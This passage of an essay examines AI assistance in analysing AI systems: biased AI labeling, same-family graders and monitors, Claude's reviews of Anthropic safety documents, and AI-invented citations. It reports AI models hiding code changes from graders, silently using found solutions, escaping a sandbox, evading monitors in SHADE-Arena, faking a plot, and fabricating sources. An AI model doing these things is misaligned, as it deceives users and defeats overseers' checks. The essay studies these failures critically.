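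Sarkar argues that people who ask how many rocks to eat already know the answer. They want something absurd to share, so Sarkar calls the wrong answer "discursively correct". The joke also depends on imagining a naive user who would believe the answer, though there may be no such person. Sarkar quotes Google's statement that "practically no one" had asked the question before the screenshots spread.

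Sarkar gives several reasons for researchers to stop presenting such answers as failures. The answers take up space that examples of real harm could fill, and they make the serious examples beside them look frivolous. They also make the search for faults look like mischief, although researchers have more systematic methods. Sarkar also says calling these answers failures is "simply wrong" because it ignores why people asked for them.

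That last argument goes too far. An answer can amuse the person who asked for it and still be false, and Sarkar accepts that subtler false answers may mislead people. A miscounted letter also reveals a limitation of the model, whatever the user's motive. The argument about space is stronger, because a memorable screenshot doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter the problem. Sarkar's paper is an essay, and it does not measure whether silly examples weaken research or discuss assistants that choose examples.

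The criticism also applies to Janelle Shane's tests of ChatGPT's apologies. The giraffe test is more memorable than the radish test but is weaker evidence, and an assistant asked for a striking example would probably choose the giraffe test.

### Who chooses the categories

An analyst with thousands of transcripts has to sort them before counting anything, and an assistant may both propose the categories and do the sorting. If the categories are "panic", "deception" and "laziness", the deleted-folder session will probably count as panic. If they are "wrong target", "missing confirmation" and "missing backup", the same session could fit any of the three. Results sorted the first way would suggest that the model has a bad temperament, while results sorted the second way would suggest that the product needs better controls.

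Bhat and colleagues used both human and AI judgment. GPT-3.5 proposed topics for a sample of the sentences, software grouped the topics into 40 clusters, and two researchers revised these into 20, for instance by combining "anxiety" and "depression" into "mental health". GPT-4o then assigned the text to the 20 topics. These choices seem reasonable, but different ones would have changed the counts.

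### When the labels change the result

Even with good categories, errors in sorting can change the conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens. LLM hacking means reaching a wrong conclusion because of the model, prompt or settings used to label the data, and it can be accidental. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

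The researchers used 18 models to repeat 37 labeling tasks from published social science, with several prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test with the human labels and again with each set of AI labels. They counted an AI-based conclusion as wrong if it differed from the human-based one on whether there was a significant difference or on the direction of that difference.

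The overall error rate gives equal weight to cases with and without a difference in the human labels:

error rate = (false differences + missed differences + reversed differences) / 2

GPT-4o's rate was 26.3% in cases where the human labels showed no difference, and its two rates for cases where they did were 31.7% and 4.3%. This gives an overall rate of about 31%, the lowest of the 18 models. The smallest models were wrong about half the time.

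By choosing among the models and prompts, the researchers could deliberately produce a false difference in 94.4% of the cases where none existed, and reverse a real difference in 68.3% of the cases where there was one. An analyst could do something similar without meaning to, by rewording the prompt whenever the chart looks odd and stopping when it looks right.

Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, because two nearly identical results can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, and errors were most common close to it. The human labels could also be wrong. The models are from the GPT-4o period, and newer ones may label more accurately. None of the tasks involved transcripts of AI sessions, so error rates on those may differ.

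The way such errors arise does not depend on the subject, however. Suppose an analyst compares 500 transcripts from model A with 500 from model B, and an assistant marks those in which the agent concealed a mistake. If the true share is p, and the assistant catches a fraction s of the real cases and wrongly flags a fraction f of the others, the report will give the share as

p × s + (1 − p) × f.

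In each of these invented examples, the assistant catches 90% of model A's real cases and wrongly flags 4% of model A's other transcripts. Only the assistant's accuracy on model B changes.

| True share, A and B | Real cases caught in B | Others wrongly flagged in B | Reported share, A and B | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 90% | 4% | 21.2% and 29.8% | Slightly smaller difference |
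| 20% and 20% | 90% | 14% | 21.2% and 29.2% | False difference |
| 20% and 30% | 60% | 4% | 21.2% and 20.8% | Hidden difference |
| 20% and 30% | 40% | 4% | 21.2% and 14.8% | Reversed difference |

When the assistant is equally accurate on both models, the reported difference is only a little too small. The serious errors occur when its accuracy differs between them. This could happen if model B apologizes at length for trivial slips and the assistant mistakes the apologies for signs of concealment, or if the assistant is more lenient toward a model from its own family. The false difference and the reversed one would both pass a standard test of statistical significance.

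Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. The labels that create the false difference are correct for 91% of the transcripts, and those that hide the real one are correct for 90%. Baumann and colleagues likewise found that, on one task, labels that scored 0.93 out of 1 for accuracy led to wrong conclusions half the time. An analyst would need to check a sample of the labels by hand for each model separately.

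Tests that used only 100 human labels found a false difference about 10% of the time, compared with 30 to 40% when the researchers added uncorrected AI labels for the remaining texts. But a sample that small can miss a real difference. With 50 transcripts from each model, even an analyst who labeled every one correctly would usually fail to detect a difference between rates of 20% and 30%.

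## When a model grades or reviews a model from its own family

AI developers produce far more transcripts than their staff can read, so they use models to grade them. The grader often comes from the same company as the model under test. Such a grader may show self-preference, grading work more leniently because it produced the work or was told that it or a sibling model did. The two models may also have a shared blind spot, an error that both tend to miss.

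### The model that debugged its own tests

Anthropic wrote in the February 2026 system card that staff, working under time pressure, used Claude Opus 4.6 "extensively" to help debug and analyze its own evaluation. A misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could use that access to tamper with its tests. Anthropic thought the risk was small because it considered its training methods unlikely to produce a model with coherent, dangerous goals and had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

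The lack of evidence is less reassuring than it sounds, because some of it may have come from tests that Opus 4.6 helped debug or analyze. A model that had successfully hidden something in those tests would also leave no evidence. The argument isn't wholly circular, because the UK AI Security Institute and the testing companies Apollo Research and Andon Labs also examined the model.

Both of Anthropic's reasons concern sabotage, but a model can also spoil an evaluation by mistake. Suppose an agent fails 20 of 200 test runs, 8 because a server crashed and 12 because the agent deleted files it should have kept. The model debugging the tests notices the crashes, blames them for all 20 failures and drops those runs. The report then shows no failures in 180 runs, when the correct figure is 12 in 192, or about 6%.

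Some setup errors reach published results. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic corrected some earlier results from the security company Gray Swan. A changed default had let several models think before answering in runs labeled "without thinking".

The February card also notes that teams in a hurry may add to the risk by accepting code changes they don't fully understand. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these cards at length, agreed with the decision to release Opus 4.6, but he wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and was not on track to get the right answer reliably for Opus 5.

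That criticism covers the whole release process, and the card partly supports it. Opus 4.6's benchmark scores had roughly reached the level where Anthropic could no longer easily use them to rule out a dangerous level of research ability, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions, including a survey of 16 employees. When test scores are less conclusive, more depends on how people interpret the results, and Opus 4.6 was helping with that too.

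### How much Claude grades

Claude models also do a lot of routine grading. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse. For their system card, Anthropic ran about 4,100 automated investigations of each model it compared, in which other models put the target through test scenarios. Claude Opus 4.8 searched training transcripts for signs that the new model was thinking about how a grader would score it. The tests generated tens of thousands of transcripts, and experts read hundreds themselves.

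Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub, a public summary of its safety tests, that a Claude model graded Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers to 1,350 pairs of political requests. An AI model also checked about 4,100 test sessions for eight kinds of misleading behavior, including flattery and false claims to have finished a task. A shared blind spot would be a particular problem with flattery, because if training has made both models treat warm agreement as good service, the grader may rate a flattering reply as helpful.

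Claude sometimes plays the user, too. In one test, a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusal training planned influence campaigns against simulated people, also played by Claude. Its score fell within the range for a higher risk level, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the score was near the test's maximum and partly because persuading a simulated person doesn't show that the model could persuade a real one.

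### Changing the name on the transcript

Anthropic measures self-preference with a label-swap test. Claude grades a transcript of unacceptable behavior, such as misleading a user or taking an unauthorized action, on a ten-point scale. The researchers tell Claude in one condition that an instance of Claude produced the transcript, and in the other that another frontier model produced the same transcript. Because only the label changes, a consistent difference between the grades must come from it.

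Mythos 5.1 was 0.1 points more lenient when it thought Claude was responsible. Anthropic called this a very small bias, but the first clear one of its kind since Claude Opus 4.7. Among earlier models, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favoritism, while Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview showed less than 0.2 points, according to hugobowne's *Section 4b*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. So the bias has not simply disappeared as the models have improved.

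If Claude inflates scores by an average of 0.1 points, it may be adding a tenth of a point to every transcript's score, which would hardly matter. Or it may be adding five points to one transcript in 50 and scoring the rest fairly. If the inflated transcripts were the worst ones, the bias could hide the failures an investigator was looking for.

The bias distorts a comparison only when it favors one side, as uneven labeling errors do. This could happen when Claude grades a Claude model against a competitor's and knows which one is the Claude model.

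### Errors that cancel out

The label-swap test cannot detect a shared blind spot, however large. Let q be the grade a transcript deserves, b the points a grader wrongly adds because it misses a fault, and p the points it adds when told that Claude produced the transcript. Leaving out random variation, the two grades are

grade with the Claude label = q + b + p

grade with the other label = q + b

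and the difference between them is p. The blind spot, b, is the same in both and cancels.

Suppose an agent claims to have tested a program when it has not, and the transcript deserves 2 out of 10. A Claude grader accepts the claim and gives 6. When told that Claude produced the transcript, it gives 6.1. The test correctly measures a self-preference of 0.1 points, but the second grade is 4.1 points too high.

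A model may also judge an action more leniently when it produced the action itself, regardless of how the action is labeled, perhaps because reasoning like its own seems sensible to it. This leniency would also be present in both conditions, so it would cancel out in the same way.

A grader from another company helps only if it makes different errors. If grader A adds b_A points by mistake and grader B adds b_B, their grades differ by b_A − b_B. If both accept the false claim about testing, they will agree and both be wrong. To measure either error on its own, researchers need transcripts whose faults they already know.

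Some of Anthropic's tests meet this condition. In SHADE-Arena, researchers give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and tell it to complete both without making a monitor suspicious. Because the researchers assigned the side task, they know what the monitor should notice. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 completed the side task undetected by the monitor, Claude Opus 4.8, in 16 to 17% of attempts when the monitor could read Mythos 5.1's reasoning, and in about 25% when it could not.

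These rates come from prompts that the researchers had optimized for stealth, so ordinary failures may be easier to catch. The rates show that one Claude model can miss serious misconduct by another, but not that it does so because the two models are related. A monitor from another company might have missed the same attempts, and testing that would require running several companies' monitors on the same transcripts.

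A model can catch errors that a related model misses. When Anthropic investigated the decline of Claude Code, Opus 4.7 found the bug that Opus 4.6 had overlooked.

A second check helps less when it tends to miss the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a grader misses 20% of concealed mistakes, and a reviewer who rereads the transcripts also misses 20%. If the misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the mistakes get past both. But if the reviewer overlooks 70% of the mistakes that the grader missed, 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% get past both. The reviewer's miss rate when tested alone is the same in both cases. An investigator who assumes independence would therefore expect 4 of every 100 concealed mistakes to get past both checks, even if the actual number is 14.

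### Claude's review of the Sonnet 5 card

Several of Anthropic's system cards from 2026 include a short review by Claude of the alignment assessment, the chapter on whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The reviewers in the June and September cards were related models, not the ones being assessed.

Claude Mythos Preview reviewed the Claude Sonnet 5 card, which was published on June 30. Anthropic gave the model a near-final draft and access to many of the company's internal Slack channels, which contained most of the staff's discussion of the assessment. The model could also send out subagents, additional AI agents that each search for something specific.

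In the prompt, Anthropic asked Claude to compare the draft with the internal discussions and look for material misrepresentations, missing concerns or other important shortcomings. Anthropic said it wanted to be as transparent as possible, but would not publish competitively sensitive information, details that could help people misuse the model, or claims it could not substantiate. It also asked Claude for a short opinion that could be published under the same limits. The public therefore reads a summary written for publication, which leaves out some of what Claude told Anthropic.

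Claude judged the draft fair and found no material misrepresentations, but listed several gaps. The text did not fully cover a pattern staff called "approval-shortcutting". The internal list of regressions in narrow categories of harm was also longer than the prose suggested, although a figure showed them all. The public wording was gentler than the internal version in one place, which Claude considered within the authors' discretion. The draft also left out a caveat in the model's favor, which was that most of the behaviors flagged by automated tests appeared only when a tester deliberately tried to provoke them.

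Claude's first version of the review raised a minor concern that the chapter omitted two regressions in how Sonnet 5 responded to suicidal users. It also raised a concern that the chapter included too little about the model leaking confidential information without being asked. Both points were gone from the review after Claude had a brief conversation with a human about what the chapter was meant to cover.

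There are reasonable explanations for the change. Anthropic had long placed messages to suicidal users outside the scope of this chapter, and the card has a separate section on mental health. Claude also looked further into the leaks and decided that they were no more common overall than in earlier models. But models often give way when a person objects, as Yao and colleagues found with correct answers to factual questions. Readers can't tell from the revised review whether Claude learned something or just deferred. Anthropic described the original concerns in a caption, so readers at least know which points to check.

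### Repeating an earlier review

When Claude came across information about its earlier reviews while searching Slack, it tended to produce a very similar review instead of starting afresh. To prevent this, Anthropic added a note asking Claude not to read or rely on discussion of those reviews, and identified places where it might find these "spoilers".

Another test suggests that this was not an isolated case. Anthropic gave Claude models coding tasks whose solutions were already in the files. Mythos 5.1 used the solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time, and Mythos Preview, the June reviewer, did so more often. An old review is a similar ready-made answer, and a reader who saw only the new review could not tell that Claude had borrowed from the old one.

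If Claude based its reviews of later cards on its first review, they add little evidence about those cards, just as repeated agreement within one conversation adds little. The note should help, but only if Claude follows it. Removing the old reviews from Claude's search results would be more reliable.

### The Fable 5.1 review

The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 used almost the same prompt, this time with Claude Mythos 5 as the reviewer. Claude called the draft "an accurate and unusually candid summary" and wrote that the figures it had spot-checked matched the underlying data. Its reservations were about what the draft left out, and Anthropic published them with its answers.

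| What Claude thought was missing | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|
| Two observations that staff had grouped with an incident in which the model read files outside its test environment | It needed approval from outside parties to describe them, and considered both less concerning than the incident it had reported |
| A borderline result on sensitive content | The result was within the range of random variation |
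| Some known gaps in the automated tests, including few scenarios for certain rare but serious behaviors | No feasible number of tests could characterize such rare behaviors well |

If a model does something harmful once in 100,000 sessions, 4,100 test sessions have only about a 4% chance of including at least one case. But more scenarios aimed at the behavior could raise those odds, so the limitation Anthropic describes for rare behaviors doesn't fully answer Claude's point about thin coverage. Readers can't assess the answer about the two observations without knowing what they were.

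Mythos 5 was not the model in the reported incident, but it was reviewing a description of something its own underlying model had also done. An outside partner had put Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to limit what it could reach. In one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 exploited a flaw to retrieve files from outside. The partner then found that Fable 5 had done the same thing, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two forms of one model.

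Mythos 5 pointed out that staff had connected the incident with two others that the card did not describe individually. In doing so, it asked for more disclosure about behavior close to its own. Self-preference might have led it to play the incident down, though one case cannot rule out such a bias.

In both reviews, the specific omissions Claude identified were things Anthropic's staff already knew. That follows from the task in the prompt, which was to check whether the draft matched the internal discussions. Such a comparison can reveal that a company has left out something its staff know, but it is much less likely to reveal a fault that nobody has noticed. A draft can also match the internal discussions perfectly when those discussions are wrong.

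Anthropic acknowledges in the same card that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught the sandbox incident and the more serious cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It also lists areas that its automated tests cover thinly, such as very long tasks and situations involving several agents.

Anthropic has published more cards since then, including those for the Claude 5.5 models and one for its newest models, which it announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the newest card at length and includes a section on outside testing of the model's capabilities.

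### The redacted incident

Claude criticized a different document more sharply. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the danger from all the company's models together and contains a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Mythos 5 was again the reviewer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the model had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and finished in 24 minutes.

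Claude first stated its conflict of interest as "a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models". It called the report candid and largely faithful to the internal record, then made three criticisms. One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data, which can make later test results less trustworthy. Anthropic had completely redacted one incident.

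Claude had no part in deciding what to redact. It read the hidden account and judged the incident one of the most informative about how well the models were aligned. It argued that Anthropic could have published a version without the sensitive details, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that addressing the first two criticisms in more detail would have been worthwhile if it had had more time. It published the report with the incident still redacted.

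Readers cannot check whether the incident deserved this description, since they know only that Claude thought it important and that Anthropic did not reject the criticism. Anthropic had asked whether the draft redacted too much, which made such an objection more likely. But the criticism was specific and did not serve the interests of Anthropic, which trained the reviewer. It is good evidence that Anthropic withheld something significant, but not of what happened or how serious it was.

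The review also showed that senior people had disagreed over whether to raise the official estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models. Anthropic raised it from "very low" to "low". An outsider who read only the final rating would not have known about the disagreement.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the document moderately reassuring, provided that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Claude's review is relevant to that condition because Claude could see material that Mowshowitz could not. But Anthropic chose the reviewer, controlled its access and published the result. The Next Web points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, could have demanded an outside audit but had not.

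The August report also corrected an omission in the February report. For 11 months, filters meant to stop Claude from helping people build biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors chat with Anthropic's models and rate them. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging that might have revealed the problem. Anthropic wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". If nobody had discussed the gap before February, a reviewer comparing that report with the staff's discussions would not have found the omission.

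### What related models are useful for

The investigation of those missing filters is a good argument for using Claude anyway. About 50,000 people had exchanged some 133 million messages and replies with the unfiltered models. At one minute per exchange, one person would need about 1,100 working years to read them all. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had sent and flag harmful biological content.

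Sonnet 5 rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

Self-preference is less of a concern here because Sonnet 5 was judging what people had written, but its blind spots still matter. Suppose the chats included ten harmful conversations and Sonnet 5 had a 50% chance of flagging each one. If its misses were independent, the chance of missing all ten would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. But if all ten contractors disguised their questions in a way that Sonnet 5 doesn't recognize, it could easily miss every one. Reading a random sample of the unflagged chats probably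 wouldn't help, because there are so many that the sample would be very unlikely to include any of the ten. Anthropic could learn more by adding disguised harmful questions to a copy of the data and counting how many Sonnet 5 flagged.

Another advantage is access to internal information. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent the documents are and how far readers can verify them. Analysts who work from published cards can point out that a claim lacks support, but they cannot know that staff had discussed two related incidents or that the internal wording was blunter.

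Companies can also give outsiders confidential material. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, received some for its review of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. But searching most of a company's internal discussion is much more intrusive, and a company may be more willing to allow it when the reviewer is its own model. Claude can also repeat the search for every new system card at short notice.

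Claude also sometimes discloses faults in its own work. During some training exercises, Claude concealed code changes from the automated system grading it. Anthropic later gave Claude models the records of these sessions and asked them to summarize their work. The request didn't mention the concealment, but Sonnet 5.5 disclosed the hidden changes 96.2% of the time. The evidence was in the record, as it was when Claude searched Slack for omissions. A model from the same family seems most useful when it has to find something already written down and a person can check what it found.

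## Whether AI help is a reason to doubt an analysis

Readers often learn that an assistant helped write an analysis without learning what it did. Some dismiss the whole analysis, while others think the help doesn't matter if the author takes responsibility. A more careful argument for doubt has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Assistants tend to distort claims of a certain kind.
2. The analysis relies on an assistant for claims of that kind.
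3. Nobody has checked those claims independently.
4. Readers should therefore be less confident in those claims than if a careful person had made them.

### Testing the premises

The first premise holds only for some kinds of claims. The evidence for it is strong when the claim is an assistant's explanation of why it did something, or its verdict on an idea the user has just proposed. The evidence is much weaker for a claim the assistant can read from a log, such as "the command had the wrong path".

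A single project can contain both reliable and unreliable work. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how Schwartz, a physics professor, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in theoretical physics. The project took two weeks instead of the usual year, and Schwartz considers the resulting paper rigorous. But he also caught Claude adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the error that made them differ.

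The second premise is hard for an outsider to establish. "We used AI tools in preparing this paper" could mean that AI corrected the spelling or that it supplied the central interpretation. In *jcksanderson's Shortform*, the forum user jcksanderson suggests that one could reproduce the discussion section of a paper on model behavior just by giving the paper to Claude Opus. That would suggest a model supplied the interpretation, although a person might have drawn the same conclusions if they were obvious. The user did not think the conclusions were necessarily bad.

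As for the third premise, a check is useful only if a wrong claim would probably fail it. Schwartz asked Claude to double-check its work, and it reported no further errors. He then discovered that Claude had largely faked a plot that looked fine. A physicist who knew what the results should look like saved the project.

When all three premises hold, confidence should fall, but not below where it stood before the analysis. Suppose a reader starts out 50% sure that failed tests led an agent to delete a folder. A careful investigator would blame the tests 80% of the time if they were the cause and 10% of the time if they weren't, so a report blaming the tests raises the probability to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. One endorsement from an assistant that agrees with wrong theories almost as often as right ones might raise it only to 52%, as in the earlier example. A reader who credited the explanation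 to the investigator and then learns that it came from such an assistant should drop from 89% to 52%. Dropping below 50% would be a mistake, because the assistant's endorsement still slightly supports the explanation.

### Judging a claim by its origin

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, so it is a mistake to reject a correct proof because Claude wrote it.

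But readers accept much of an analysis on the author's word. For those claims, the author's reliability is a large part of the reader's evidence, so it is reasonable to ask about it. The argument above applies only to such claims and gives no reason to doubt a proof the reader has worked through or a log line the reader has seen.

Claims about motive, such as "the agent panicked", are the hardest to check, because readers cannot confirm them even with the full transcript. If the author has not published the transcripts, readers must also take any summary of them on trust. They can check a count, such as a finding that agents concealed mistakes in 12% of sessions, only if they have the sessions and know what the author counted as concealment.

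Even when a claim can be checked, checking takes time. Finding one command in a log might take a minute, while recounting thousands of sessions could take weeks. Few readers will do a recount like that, so it makes sense to use where a claim came from to decide what to check first. Readers also have to trust that the author has not left out something important.

### "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking"

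In June 2025, a paper with an AI as its first author became the most popular reply to Apple researchers' study of AI failures. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) gave puzzles of increasing size to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the models' accuracy fell to almost zero, and they wrote less working even though they had room for more.

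The dispute came to focus on two of the puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

"The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" listed Claude Opus as first author and Alex Lawsen, a human writer and researcher, as second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the main models in Apple's tests, so a Claude model was helping to defend a closely related model. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said he meant the paper as a joke and that it was full of errors.

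One objection was correct and important. Apple had used a boat for three people in every River Crossing puzzle with more than three pairs, but with that boat the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so Apple had scored models as failing puzzles that cannot be solved. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) gives the general rule that a boat for k people is enough for any number of pairs if k is at least 4, and otherwise for at most 2k − 1 pairs, which is five when k = 3. Readers can check the six-pair case with a short program instead of trusting Claude or Lawsen. Six pairs make twelve people, and each of them and the boat can be on either bank, so the program has at most 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements to search.

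The flaw weakens Apple's conclusion less than it might seem. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models they tested mostly failed from three pairs onward, and that the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. But when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable puzzles only, it reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Apple did not test Gemini, so this result doesn't overturn Apple's measurements, but it shows that larger River Crossing puzzles aren't always harder.

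Another objection was that the solutions to large Tower of Hanoi puzzles were too long for the models to write out. This is true of the largest puzzles. Apple allowed 64,000 tokens, and if each move takes about ten tokens, the shortest solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000. Apple has since dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks. But length doesn't explain why the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, because eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Although Apple's prompt also told the models to write out complete lists of moves while thinking, about 25 copies of that solution would fit within the limit. The first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves.

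Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the length objection by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time. It still struggled at around eight disks. They conclude that both output limits and real limits in the model's reasoning contributed to the failures.

The abstract of the reply's corrected version, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), also describes "preliminary experiments" in which models did well on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles when they could write a program that generates the moves. This is plausible, but writing a well-known program is a different task from carrying out hundreds of steps. Shojaee and colleagues had given models the algorithm, and the models still failed at about the same point.

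Lawrence Chan of METR also raised the point about programs in his own critique, *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. Chan thinks that a model that offers a working script shows a functional understanding of the puzzle. Whether that counts as reasoning depends on how one defines the word. The quality of the argument doesn't depend on whether Chan or Claude makes it.

The author order was a poor guide to who did what. According to the corrected version, Lawsen found the River Crossing flaw, and a mistaken assumption about tokens came from a human commenter. Someone who rejected the paper because Claude was its first author would have dismissed Lawsen's correct finding and blamed Claude for the commenter's mistake.

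### How the reply spread

Many readers made the opposite error of believing too much of the paper. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* introduced it as a new paper, "importantly, co-authored by a reasoning LLM itself", but declined to judge who was right. Sukhareva complained in *On Illusion of Thinking* that people were reposting it as though it had entirely refuted Apple. The abstract of a follow-up paper, reprinted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025), called it "a compelling critique".

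Months later, in November, a machine learning journal club discussed the joke reply as the work of Anthropic researchers. After a colleague at Anthropic explained the mistake, Shin (2025) added a correction to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a blog post named after Apple's paper. Shin kept the club's own criticisms of Apple's experiments because they did not depend on the reply. Shin was right to do both, because the false belief about Anthropic may have made the reply seem more authoritative but had no bearing on whether the puzzles were solvable.

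Lawsen had expected readers to recognize the satire. *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes from his later account, in which he says he realised he'd "messed up" when he heard from a researcher who regularly had to review conference submissions of about the same quality.

Reasoning models have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) calls this turnaround "intellectual whiplash". The medals are evidence against any broad claim that such models cannot reason. They don't strengthen the reply's objection about tokens, which concerned why particular models failed at particular puzzles in 2025.

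### Invented sources in a court case and a book

The errors in the reply to Apple were mostly in its arguments. AI assistants also invent sources, and two experts on AI and truth have published work under their own names that cited these invented sources.

In 2024, Jeff Hancock, director of the Stanford Social Media Lab, wrote an expert declaration for Minnesota's attorney general. The state was defending a law against using deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) to harm political candidates or influence elections. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), Hancock's task was to explain the dangers of deepfakes. Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* reports that he had used GPT-4o to help draft the declaration, which cited two articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

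The law's opponents argued that the court should exclude the whole declaration because the fabrication "calls into question its conclusory assertions" (quoted in WFIN's *Stanford prof accused of using AI to fake testimony in Minnesota case*). Hancock acknowledged the errors and asked to correct the three citations, according to the law firm Dechert (2024). The judge excluded the declaration in January 2025 (PPC Land, *Minnesota court rejects expert testimony tainted by AI generated citations*).

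Other research may support everything Hancock wrote about the harm deepfakes do, even though the articles he cited are missing, and a specialist would probably have reached the same view without GPT-4o. If so, GPT-4o invented some of the support for his conclusion but didn't determine the conclusion, so this was probably not contamination. The judge still had good reason to exclude the declaration. Courts rely on experts to report what the research shows, and correcting three citations would not have shown the judge how carefully Hancock had checked the rest.

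Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effects on truth, came out in May 2026. Wired had just published an excerpt when The New York Times reported more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations in the book (Knibbs, 2026, *We Asked the Future of Truth Author to Explain*). Rosenbaum called them accidental and took responsibility. The Times story, which also ran in the Miami Herald as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, includes responses from four of the people quoted, which show that the errors were not equally serious.

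| Person quoted | What was wrong | Effect on the book's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Meredith Broussard, journalism scholar | The words are real, but they come from a radio interview and not from the book cited | None, once the author corrects the source |
| Lee McIntyre, philosopher | Part of the wording is invented, although McIntyre calls the ideas "concordant with my work" | Small, since a paraphrase could replace the quotation |
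| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | Swisher never said it | The claim loses Swisher's authority and has to stand on its own |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist | The words are not in Barrett's book, and Barrett says they are wrong | The claim loses its scientific support |

The invented Barrett quotations come closest to contamination. They explain what young people mean by "feels true" as a process that combines emotional and social signals. Barrett rejects this because she thinks signals are emotional or social only when the brain interprets them that way. An author working from her book would have had to write something different, so here the invention changed what the passage claims.

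Rosenbaum said that the errors do not "diminish the larger questions that the book raises". That is true of the questions, which need no evidence, but the book's answers do need it. Readers would have to check each answer to find out which ones relied on invented quotations.

The acknowledgments disclosed that Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing. But those tasks cover almost everything an author does, so the disclosure gave readers no reason to check Barrett's words before Broussard's. Bruce Barcott, a nonfiction author who edits the newsletter AI Humanist, argues that the AI help would not have mattered if Rosenbaum had checked the facts and quotations before publication. He is right about the quotations, but a fact-checker would be less likely to notice if an assistant had steered the author toward some experts and away from others.

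### Writing about contamination with an AI

Tuor's essay warns about AI help but was written with an AI, so it may appear to refute itself. If AI help makes analyses of AI unreliable, the essay is unreliable too.

But an unreliable essay can still be right. If an AI helps to write the claim "everything an AI helps to write is false", the claim refutes itself, but no such contradiction arises if the claim is "AI help often distorts analyses of AI". If that second claim is true, readers have a reason not to accept it just because the essay makes it, but they can still judge it by whatever examples and experiments they can check.

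The essay's own faults may be examples of the failure it describes. If the transcript shows that an assistant credited the author with the assistant's own idea while drafting an essay on false credit, that is a genuine case, but only one. The author also has to allow for evidence against the theory. If the author treats errors in the draft as proof of contamination, and a lack of errors as proof that the assistant hides its influence well, no draft could count against the theory.

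Claude's agreement with an analysis adds very little support for its thesis, even when the thesis is that Claude manipulates people. Readers who would ignore Claude's defense of its own conduct should be just as wary when it admits to misconduct.

### Human authors with a stake

The argument for doubt applies equally to human authors with a stake in the outcome. Both sides of the dispute over Apple's paper provide examples.

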